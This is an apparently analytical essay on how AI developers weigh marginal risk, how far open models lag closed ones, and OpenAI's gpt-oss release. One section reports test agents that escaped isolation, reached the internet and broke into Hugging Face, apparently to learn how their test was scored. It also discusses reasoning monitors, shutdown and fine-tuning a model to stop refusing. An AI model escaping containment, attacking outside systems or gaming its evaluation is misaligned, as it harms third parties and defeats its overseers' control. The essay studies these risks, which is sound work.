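Failures at the major developers are probably not fully independent, because the developers have so much in common. But a catastrophe would also depend on things that vary between companies, such as how well they secure their computers and whether anyone is watching when a model misbehaves. A developer that can't tell how closely its failures would match its rivals' shouldn't assume that its own precautions achieve nothing.

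Correlation also makes one company's discovery more useful to the others. If a developer finds a dangerous tendency, shuts down the model and explains what happened, its rivals can look for the same tendency in their own models before it causes harm, and they are more likely to find it if the models are similar.

None of this reduces the benefit of preventing ordinary accidents. If two chatbots have the same flaw and would each injure 100 people, repairing one still spares 100 people.

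### The comparison with virus laboratories

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who objects to how AI companies use marginal risk, compares these companies to laboratories doing gain-of-function research. Such research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study the danger. He imagines a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argues that if its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless, that obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

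The arithmetic mostly supports him, but less so over longer periods. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic, and two together have a 21.4% chance. Closing one lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points, which is 89% of the reduction it would achieve if the other didn't exist. Over ten years, the small monthly risk accumulates if nobody fixes it, and the other laboratory alone has a 70% chance of starting a pandemic. Closing the first then achieves only 30% of the reduction it would achieve without the other.

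Looking only at the risk from a single laboratory can be misleading. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* says that the yearly risk of a pandemic from any particular facility is probably low, but becomes much higher when added up over many facilities and years. As of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals.

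Biologists sometimes reason in the way Krueger rejects. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more fairly low, but they are less likely to accept work on a new pathogen. So the comparison doesn't show that reasoning from marginal risk is illegitimate in itself. Williams and colleagues add that biosecurity research, unlike frontier AI, is strictly regulated. But that regulation has had gaps. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, complained that no international rules existed for deciding whether a proposed project to make dangerous flu viruses more contagious should go ahead.

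Krueger also argued that because there are between three and ten frontier developers, depending on who counts, one developer's marginal risk should still be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total risk of extinction is unacceptable, he argued, dividing it by ten is unlikely to make it acceptable.

A critic replied with an example in which this division fails badly. Three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever is first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

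Both calculations are correct for the risks they assume. With ten developers at 1% each, removing one lowers the total risk by roughly a tenth, from 9.6% to 8.6%, as Krueger said. At 80% each, the developers' risks overlap so much that dividing the total by the number of developers is badly wrong. Krueger accepted the correction and added two complications. Similar technology makes failures correlated, so one developer's marginal risk is smaller than his division suggests. But extra developers also intensify competition, which might encourage everyone to take more risks.

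Another critic thought Krueger was attacking an argument nobody makes. This critic said that people at AI companies justify their work by believing it improves the odds of a good future, not by calling their marginal risk small. Krueger answered that he was criticising marginal risk as an institutional practice, not any particular person's motives. The practice does exist, since some companies have written comparisons with rivals into their safety policies. But the critic is right that the comparison with a careless laboratory does not refute people who think their own work makes the world safer. Refuting them would require showing that the benefits they expect are unlikely or too small.

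### What OpenAI stopped in July 2026, and what it didn't

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several of its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher found in records that OpenAI let them examine. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

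METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long records to read that they left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. But METR and OpenAI both report that agents broke out of a test and attacked outside systems, and that OpenAI had not intended this.

Substitution played no role when OpenAI stopped the agents. No malicious customer was involved who could have moved to an open model, and the agents would not have continued on a competitor's servers just because the competitor had a similar model.

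OpenAI could also stop the models thoroughly once it decided to. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led staff to halt the running tests, and the next day they blocked that test from running at all. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work using the family of models mainly responsible and had locked away the weights, although on 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still running. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. If thousands of strangers had held copies of the weights, none of these steps would have stopped them from running the model.

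But the power to stop the agents did not protect Hugging Face. The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Many of the agents' runs had already ended by then, and METR could not determine why so many stopped when they did. OpenAI's intervention interrupted only later activity, including an intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems.

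OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to the hacking test, but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

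According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI later ran the software on records of the incident and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

So the value of a shutdown capability also depends on whether the developer uses it in time. If the chance of that is q, the expected reduction in catastrophic risk becomes:

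q × p(1 − p)^(n−1)

If two developers each have a 1% risk of producing a dangerous model, the second developer's existence takes away only 1% of the value of the first developer's ability to stop its own. If the first developer has a 50% chance of noticing the danger and acting in time, that ability loses half its value. The developer would therefore gain far more from better monitoring, and from staff with clear authority to stop a run, than it loses because a rival has a similar model.

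OpenAI has made changes of this kind. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during training and tests if the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases automatically. These rules should raise q, though people can still misjudge an alert, as they did in June.

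A model would be much harder to stop if it had copied its own weights to computers outside the company. Krueger points out that people would then have to find or contain every copy.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. In its later tests, running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made them more than 100 times less likely to attack the computers around them. People who run an open model can leave out protections like these, and if their agents then attack other computers, the model's developer cannot stop them.

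## How far behind are open models, and what is the lead worth?

In 2026, researchers estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by between about two and eight months, depending on the skill and the method. The gap matters because a closed developer's restrictions are most effective while no open model can do the same job. Whether an open model is "comparable" therefore depends on the job and the date.

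### How Epoch measures the gap

Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind the best models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day in a period, it finds the open model with the highest score so far. It then finds the last day on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that open model, and counts the days since. The gap is the average of these counts.

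In April 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. So closed models had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before it appeared.

These scores are uncertain, though. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released three days later. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time with a different random sample of the benchmark results. If the open model scores higher than an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having caught up. This threshold is generous to open models, because one that is probably worse can still count as having caught up.

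In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had been an average of three months behind since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months, or 8 points. The 2026 gap would have been six months if Epoch had counted an open model as caught up only when it scored higher outright, so the choice of rule affects the estimate more than the choice of period does.

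### The gap in hacking

Most people whom a developer bans for hacking care mainly about how well a replacement model can hack. AISI measured the gap between open and closed models in hacking alone, using 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill and a few simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

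AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These two closed models from April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) used the same index to estimate that GLM-5.3, by then the strongest open model on it, was at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

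AISI and Epoch used different tests and examined different open models, so their results do not show that the gap widened again between summer and autumn. Both results are consistent with a lead of about half a year in hacking, which is longer than Epoch's main estimate of the lead in general ability.

### After the closed releases of November 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. It uses a different index, produced by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

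Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 between those two dates. It set a record of 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) and scored 368 on Raschka's index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. But the lag in days grew from 64 to 93 only because 29 days had passed without a better open model, and it would have grown by the same amount however high Fable 5.2 had scored.

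Raschka's date can be used to test a forecast made in June. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. The forecast was nearly right on that index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that the model had scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. However, Dborin did not take his forecast very seriously. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average gap had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

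### Why points and months do not convert at a fixed rate

A gap in points measures how much better the best closed model is than the best open one today, while a gap in months measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open one. Closed models improve in jumps and at a changing pace, so the same gap in points can correspond to different numbers of months. An 8-point gap would always be a four-month gap only if closed models improved by exactly two points every month.

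Epoch compares its 8-point gap in 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, yet Epoch estimates that open models lag by only four months. This is partly because the points figure is a simple difference in scores, while the months figure counts an open model as having caught up when its score is close.

The point scale also changes when Epoch adds new results and recalculates the index. OpenAI's o3 model was about 6 points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 data, but less than 3 points below in the May 2026 data. So we can't conclude much from the rise from 7 points to 8 between Epoch's two reports.

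When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models lag by about 4.4 months and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open models can. If the doubling took 11 months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.32 times as long.

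The current gap in ability between open and closed models is more useful than the lag in months for estimating what a banned user loses. The lag helps estimate how long defenders have before an open model can do what a closed one does now.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. *Kimi K3*, an article in the open-model newsletter Interconnects, called it clearly the strongest open model ever released. The model ranked second on one broad index of ability, third on another behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in a ranking for building web pages.

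Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the top US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 real security flaws into working attacks. The flaws were in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

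On AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes carry out a full attack on a small, weakly defended network without human help once it has a way in. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

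If scores on the Chrome test are a fair guide to usefulness, Kimi K3 was about 42% as effective as the top closed models at this kind of job. By the earlier formula, if 90% of banned users switched to Kimi K3, the ban would keep about 62% of its value. For a job like building a fake bank website, where Kimi K3 is as good as any model, the same ban would keep very little of its value.

This calculation applies only to attackers who had full use of the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with some safeguards turned off, to measure the most they could do. An attacker who could not get past the safeguards would lose less by switching to an open model.

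Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July and seems to have done so on that day. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind when its weights came out, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before 27 July.

Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves. With the same compression as gpt-oss-120b, whose 117 billion weights take up 65 gigabytes, Kimi K3 would take up about 1,560 gigabytes. That would fill about twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the text the model is working on would need more. The model saves computation by using only 16 of its 896 "experts", or groups of weights, at a time, but all the weights still have to be in memory. Even Moonshot, the model's developer, had to pause new subscriptions after the launch. Most users will therefore depend on a hosting company, which could cut them off.

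### What the averages hide

Some open models do better on public benchmarks than on tests their developers have never seen. When CAISI evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, DeepSeek's own results suggested it matched closed models released about two months earlier. CAISI's tests, which included private ones, put it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On problems from a Princeton University maths competition for high-school students, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

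CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek might have picked benchmarks where its model did well, or trained the model with those benchmarks in mind. Epoch mentions similar evidence about open models in general and says its own estimate may therefore be too low.

Old benchmarks can hide a gap even when no model has been trained to do well on them. If every good model scores 96%, the scores no longer show which is better. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one fixed set of benchmarks to judge models from different years, because each benchmark is specific to its era.

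An average also combines skills that matter for safety with skills that don't. In its collection of findings on open models, Epoch AI reports that they trailed by about seven months on a test of understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture, a gap that probably has no bearing on misuse. More importantly, a developer can deliberately make its model worse at dangerous tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from the model before releasing the weights. If this worked, the model could be two months behind in general ability and much further behind in hacking, so an attacker might prefer the older GLM-5.3.

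All of these comparisons leave out models that closed developers have built but not released, so those developers' real lead in ability is longer than the published figures. This extra lead does not make banning a customer more useful, because customers can't misuse a model they can't access. It matters more for accidents inside the company, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

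If open developers copy closed models, the lead could depend partly on what closed developers do. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. Copying could produce such results if Anthropic's models refuse many hacking requests, because the copier would collect few good answers about hacking. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and Interconnects argues that copying contributed little to a model this strong.

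If copying helps a lot, a closed developer can lengthen its lead by limiting who can use a new model, because rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use. If copying doesn't help much, open developers will reach the same abilities about as soon whether or not access is limited.

### What a lead of several months is worth

Part of the value of the lead is the chance that people discover a danger before open models catch up. Suppose someone finds that a new closed model can help people break into a common kind of hospital computer. If no open model can do this yet, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, and the attackers have nothing equally good to use. The same response achieves much less if an open model can already do it.

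Assume that dangerous uses surface at a constant rate, after T months on average. The chance that a particular one is still undiscovered after L months is e^(−L/T), so the share that people discover within a lead of L months is:

share found during the lead = 1 − e^(−L/T)

Nobody knows T, so the table shows the result for three invented values of T, with leads of two, four and seven months. These leads roughly match, in order, the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Epoch's average gap for early 2026, and the highest recent estimate for hacking.

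| Average time for a danger to surface | 2-month lead | 4-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 74% | 90% |
| 6 months | 28% | 49% | 69% |
| 12 months | 15% | 28% | 44% |

If T is six months, a four-month lead covers about half of the dangers, and three more months would cover another fifth. Finding dangers twice as fast, which cuts T to three months, has the same effect as doubling the lead to eight months, because only the ratio of the lead to T matters. A developer can hire more testers to find dangers faster, but it has little control over its rivals.

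The developer also needs time to respond. If it takes a month to understand the danger and build a filter, the developer can respond within a four-month lead only to dangers that surface in the first three months. With T at six months, the share of dangers that surface early enough falls from 49% to 39%.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. Many people test a new model in its first weeks, so obvious dangers may surface quickly, which would make a short lead more valuable than the table suggests. Other dangers may appear only once people have built tools around the model and learned to use it well, which would make a short lead less valuable.

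The formula is about misuse, not accidents, and even for misuse some value remains after the lead ends, because not every banned user switches.

A developer that keeps releasing better models can stay a few months ahead of open models, but its lead in any particular ability still ends. If GPT-5.5 can do something dangerous today, an open model will probably be able to do it within a year, and nobody will be able to withdraw that model completely. The lead delays the danger, and how much good that does depends on what people do with the time. The lead also matters for company policy, since Anthropic has made a commitment that applies when it is ahead.

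People disagree about how much harm the delay prevents. Interconnects argued in July 2026 that publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would have done relatively little damage, though it acknowledged having few public tests of hacking ability to support this. But it also predicted much stronger models, and said it was very safe for the best ones to be available in a controlled form several months before similar open models.

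### Staged access

A developer can use its lead by giving a new model to a few chosen users before everyone else. These might include security researchers who look for dangerous uses, or companies that use the model to find flaws in their own software. Early access gives defenders more time with the model before most attackers can use it. It also lets the developer change its safeguards while there are few users, or cancel the wider release.

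OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it first offered as a restricted preview in June 2026. Interconnects already counted OpenAI's best model as public a few days after Kimi K3 launched in mid-July, so the restricted stage lasted at most about seven weeks. With T at six months, about 24% of dangers would surface in seven weeks if the testers found them as quickly as the public would. The testers might be slower because there are fewer of them, or faster because they are experts looking for problems.

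By mid-August, Z.ai was reporting that its open model GLM-5.3 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. So companies had less than three months from the start of the preview to find and fix their flaws before an open model could find them.

Some defenders probably gained from the preview, but it is hard to say how much. A good measure would be how many of the flaws its users found were fixed on people's machines before an open model could have found them. Counting every flaw they found would exaggerate the benefit, because a fix protects people only once they install it.

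Publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues found this in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) when they tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, which has more than 200 million users. If a defender uses a restricted model to find a flaw and publishes the fix, an attacker with an open model can start from the fix instead of having to find the flaw. The defender's head start is useful only if people get the update before they are attacked.

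A seven-week preview favours organisations that can update quickly. A browser maker can update most of its users within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to install a fix, so it would gain little from the preview even if it were invited.

Defenders who are not invited to use a closed developer's best model have to use what is available, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. A good open model was more useful to a company in that position than the closed developers' lead. A developer that keeps its best model from attackers also keeps it from most of their victims, so whom it invites matters a great deal.

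Open developers can also stage access before they publish the weights. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished its safety work. Moonshot waited 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, which gave UK AISI and CAISI time to run their hacking tests and publish the results four days before the weights came out. But if dangers take six months to surface on average, only about 6% of them would surface in those 11 days, while Moonshot could still withhold the weights.

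Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of some closed models before release, but The Next Web reported that it does not yet cover open ones. Review before release could do more good for an open model, since its developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

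## Did open rivals push OpenAI to release gpt-oss?

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so it could no longer withdraw them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that Chinese open models were a large part of the reason. He may have meant that competition made OpenAI want an open model of its own, which good evidence supports. There is weaker evidence that rivals' models made OpenAI think losing control of gpt-oss would do little harm. OpenAI could have thought so anyway, because it judged gpt-oss too weak to be very dangerous, whatever rivals had published.

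### From DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss

OpenAI had considered an open model long before it worried about China. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, made public through the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Altman wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before Stability, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The first effect might also appeal to someone worried about safety, but the second is a purely commercial aim. In the end, OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss.

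In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that could work through difficult problems at a much lower cost than its competitors. On 31 January, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights during a question-and-answer session. Altman replied that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history, which Fortune used as its headline in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). But in the full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he added that this was his personal view, that not everyone at OpenAI shared it, and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI* reports that in the same session he called DeepSeek's model very good and expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in previous years.

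The priority had apparently risen by March, when Altman announced that an open-weight model was coming. In June he delayed it until later in the summer, and PhoneArena's *'Something unexpected': OpenAI delays open-weights model, teases surprise twist* reported his explanation that the team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. On 11 July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) quotes him as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The models came out 25 days after this second delay.

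OpenAI's July delay for extra tests suggests that competition did not make it abandon caution completely. Chinese developers, including Moonshot, were releasing open models that summer, so waiting put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. But we don't know whether the tests led to any changes in the models, or what result would have made OpenAI cancel the release.

Altman described the role of competition most directly at a press briefing in August. According to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*, he said it was clear that without a release, the world would mostly build on Chinese open models. He said this was not the only factor in the decision, but it "loomed large".

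Altman had a reason to emphasise China, since American politicians were more likely to welcome a release that countered Chinese influence than one that only won customers. But the timing supports his account, because OpenAI had the idea in 2022, did not act on it for almost three years, and then announced a model about two months after R1 appeared. Without DeepSeek, OpenAI would probably not have released gpt-oss in 2025, though it might have released something similar later.

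### Customers, developers and Washington

Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason OpenAI released gpt-oss. Businesses wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models for many uses, and OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its lead over competitors shrank.

OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a product for developers who wanted to build on their own systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "complementary" to the company's other products (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). OpenAI's model card says the models also work with the interface developers use for its paid models. A developer who starts with the free model can therefore switch to a paid one without rewriting much code, which presumably appealed to OpenAI.

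Some customers could not use a hosted model at all. BrainAI Pro's *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI policy statement, mentions governments and institutions that must keep sensitive data under local control. In that statement, OpenAI also argued that open and closed models could complement each other if both were built on "American rails". Altman said he was excited for the world to build on open American AI that reflected democratic values. This matched government policy. Gordon's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* reports that Michael Kratsios said that month that the United States was committed to supporting open-weight models.

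These motives are hard to separate from competition. In 2022, a hospital that had to keep its records on site could not have downloaded anything close to OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI lost little by not offering it one. By 2025, the hospital could download DeepSeek or Qwen. Similarly, the United States had little need for an American alternative to Chinese models before those models existed. Altman said that Chinese models were not the only factor, but some of the other factors may have mattered mainly because of them.

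A few weeks before the release, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave a more general explanation of why some AI companies publish their models and others don't. Leading companies can charge a premium for access to their models, so they have a clear reason not to give them away. Companies that can't compete at the frontier publish their models to show how advanced they are, and they gain a lot of goodwill. OpenAI led in closed models but was late to open ones, so it had reason to publish a good model and keep its best ones closed.

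At the launch, OpenAI declined to publish benchmark comparisons between gpt-oss and Chinese open models, saying that others could test the models and make up their own minds. But it did compare them on tests of dangerous biological knowledge.

### What OpenAI tested before giving up control

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned a nearly finished version of the model as this attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

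The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. With a little adjustment, this training did not reduce its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while answering expert questions, and to find mistakes that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

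The team compared the biology results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of the closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. Because OpenAI could do little about gpt-oss after release, the team gave more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases to how much harm the model would add beyond what existing technology allowed. This is the clearest evidence that rivals' models affected how OpenAI judged giving up control of gpt-oss.

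DeepSeek can't undo its release, so its open model is a more reliable baseline for gpt-oss than a rival's closed model would be. If OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with a closed model, the rival might have withdrawn that model the next day and left gpt-oss as the main source of danger. OpenAI can't undo its own release either, though, which gives it more reason to worry about the total harm.

The biology results for the maliciously fine-tuned model were:

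| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to look up) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory instructions) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about making biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
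| TroubleshootingBench (experiments that went wrong) | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might still add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered. When they tested it without malicious fine-tuning or web browsing, at least one other open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

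TroubleshootingBench is an exception. Experts with doctorates wrote its questions from procedures they had carried out themselves and that weren't available online, so models could not have memorised the answers. Even the ordinary gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the open rivals. This test might be a better guide to practical help in a laboratory than the tests where the models were level. If so, "a small amount" may be an underestimate, though one test of 52 procedures isn't enough to be sure.

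In the hacking tests, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with open rivals. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3. Malicious fine-tuning improved gpt-oss's scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and without hints no model completed any of the simulated attacks on networks. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk detection.

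OpenAI's safety policy also has a High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold, and the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall. OpenAI could have used this to justify the release even if DeepSeek had never existed. The team wrote that their results contributed to the decision, citing the model's own capability level and its similarity to other open models. The comparison with rivals therefore supported the decision, but OpenAI may not have needed it.

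The study probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added beyond rival models, because the team did not fine-tune them for misuse. But it may have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools. Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run and retrain a model. Since gpt-oss-120b fits on one data-centre chip, an attacker might prefer it to a larger model with the same score. The team worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, although *OpenAI releases gpt-oss*, a copy of the company's announcement, says that outside experts reviewed the team's method.

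### A standard that moves with the market

OpenAI's baseline changes whenever a rival publishes a better open model, and this happened during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its results include neither. Repeating the comparison with them might have made gpt-oss appear to add less risk, even though gpt-oss itself had not changed.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small steps could make open models dangerous, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

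OpenAI's High threshold could prevent this because it does not rise with each release. But in August 2025 the threshold and the comparison with rivals both favoured releasing gpt-oss, so the decision does not show which one OpenAI would follow if they conflicted.

The added-risk comparison and the threshold are more likely to conflict now. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, which can turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, so OpenAI could publish a model much better at hacking than gpt-oss and still correctly call the added risk small. The threshold would then have to prevent the release, but a clause in OpenAI's safety policy allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals.

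### How much control did OpenAI give up?

OpenAI gave up nearly all control over the two gpt-oss models. It published them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone change them and sell products that use them. It also published a short usage policy, but has little means of enforcing it.

OpenAI kept control of its more capable models, including o3 and GPT-5, which it released two days after gpt-oss. It also kept its training data and methods private. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, the company trained the models in a similar way to its closed o4-mini, so users got the benefits of that training without learning how to reproduce it. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had deliberately used only publicly known components in the models' design. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that this was the best a company could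 do to help the public without risking its main business.

These precautions protected OpenAI's business but did little to limit misuse. On SecureBio's tests, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3. Releasing gpt-oss therefore made OpenAI's bans from o3 less useful, because someone banned for seeking help with a dangerous virus could now get similar help by retraining gpt-oss, if they had the money and skill.

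Releasing gpt-oss probably didn't much reduce the safety value of OpenAI's ability to shut down its models, because DeepSeek's open model scored only a few points lower. OpenAI also kept full control of ChatGPT Agent, a closed model from July 2025 that it had treated as High capability in biology, so it gave up little of its power over the most dangerous abilities its models had at the time.

OpenAI had tried to build some protection into the weights by filtering harmful material from the training data and roughly halving several sets of biology data. But Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which was trained on the full sets. Halving the data therefore seems to have done little to make up for the controls OpenAI lost.

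### OpenAI's position after Kimi K3

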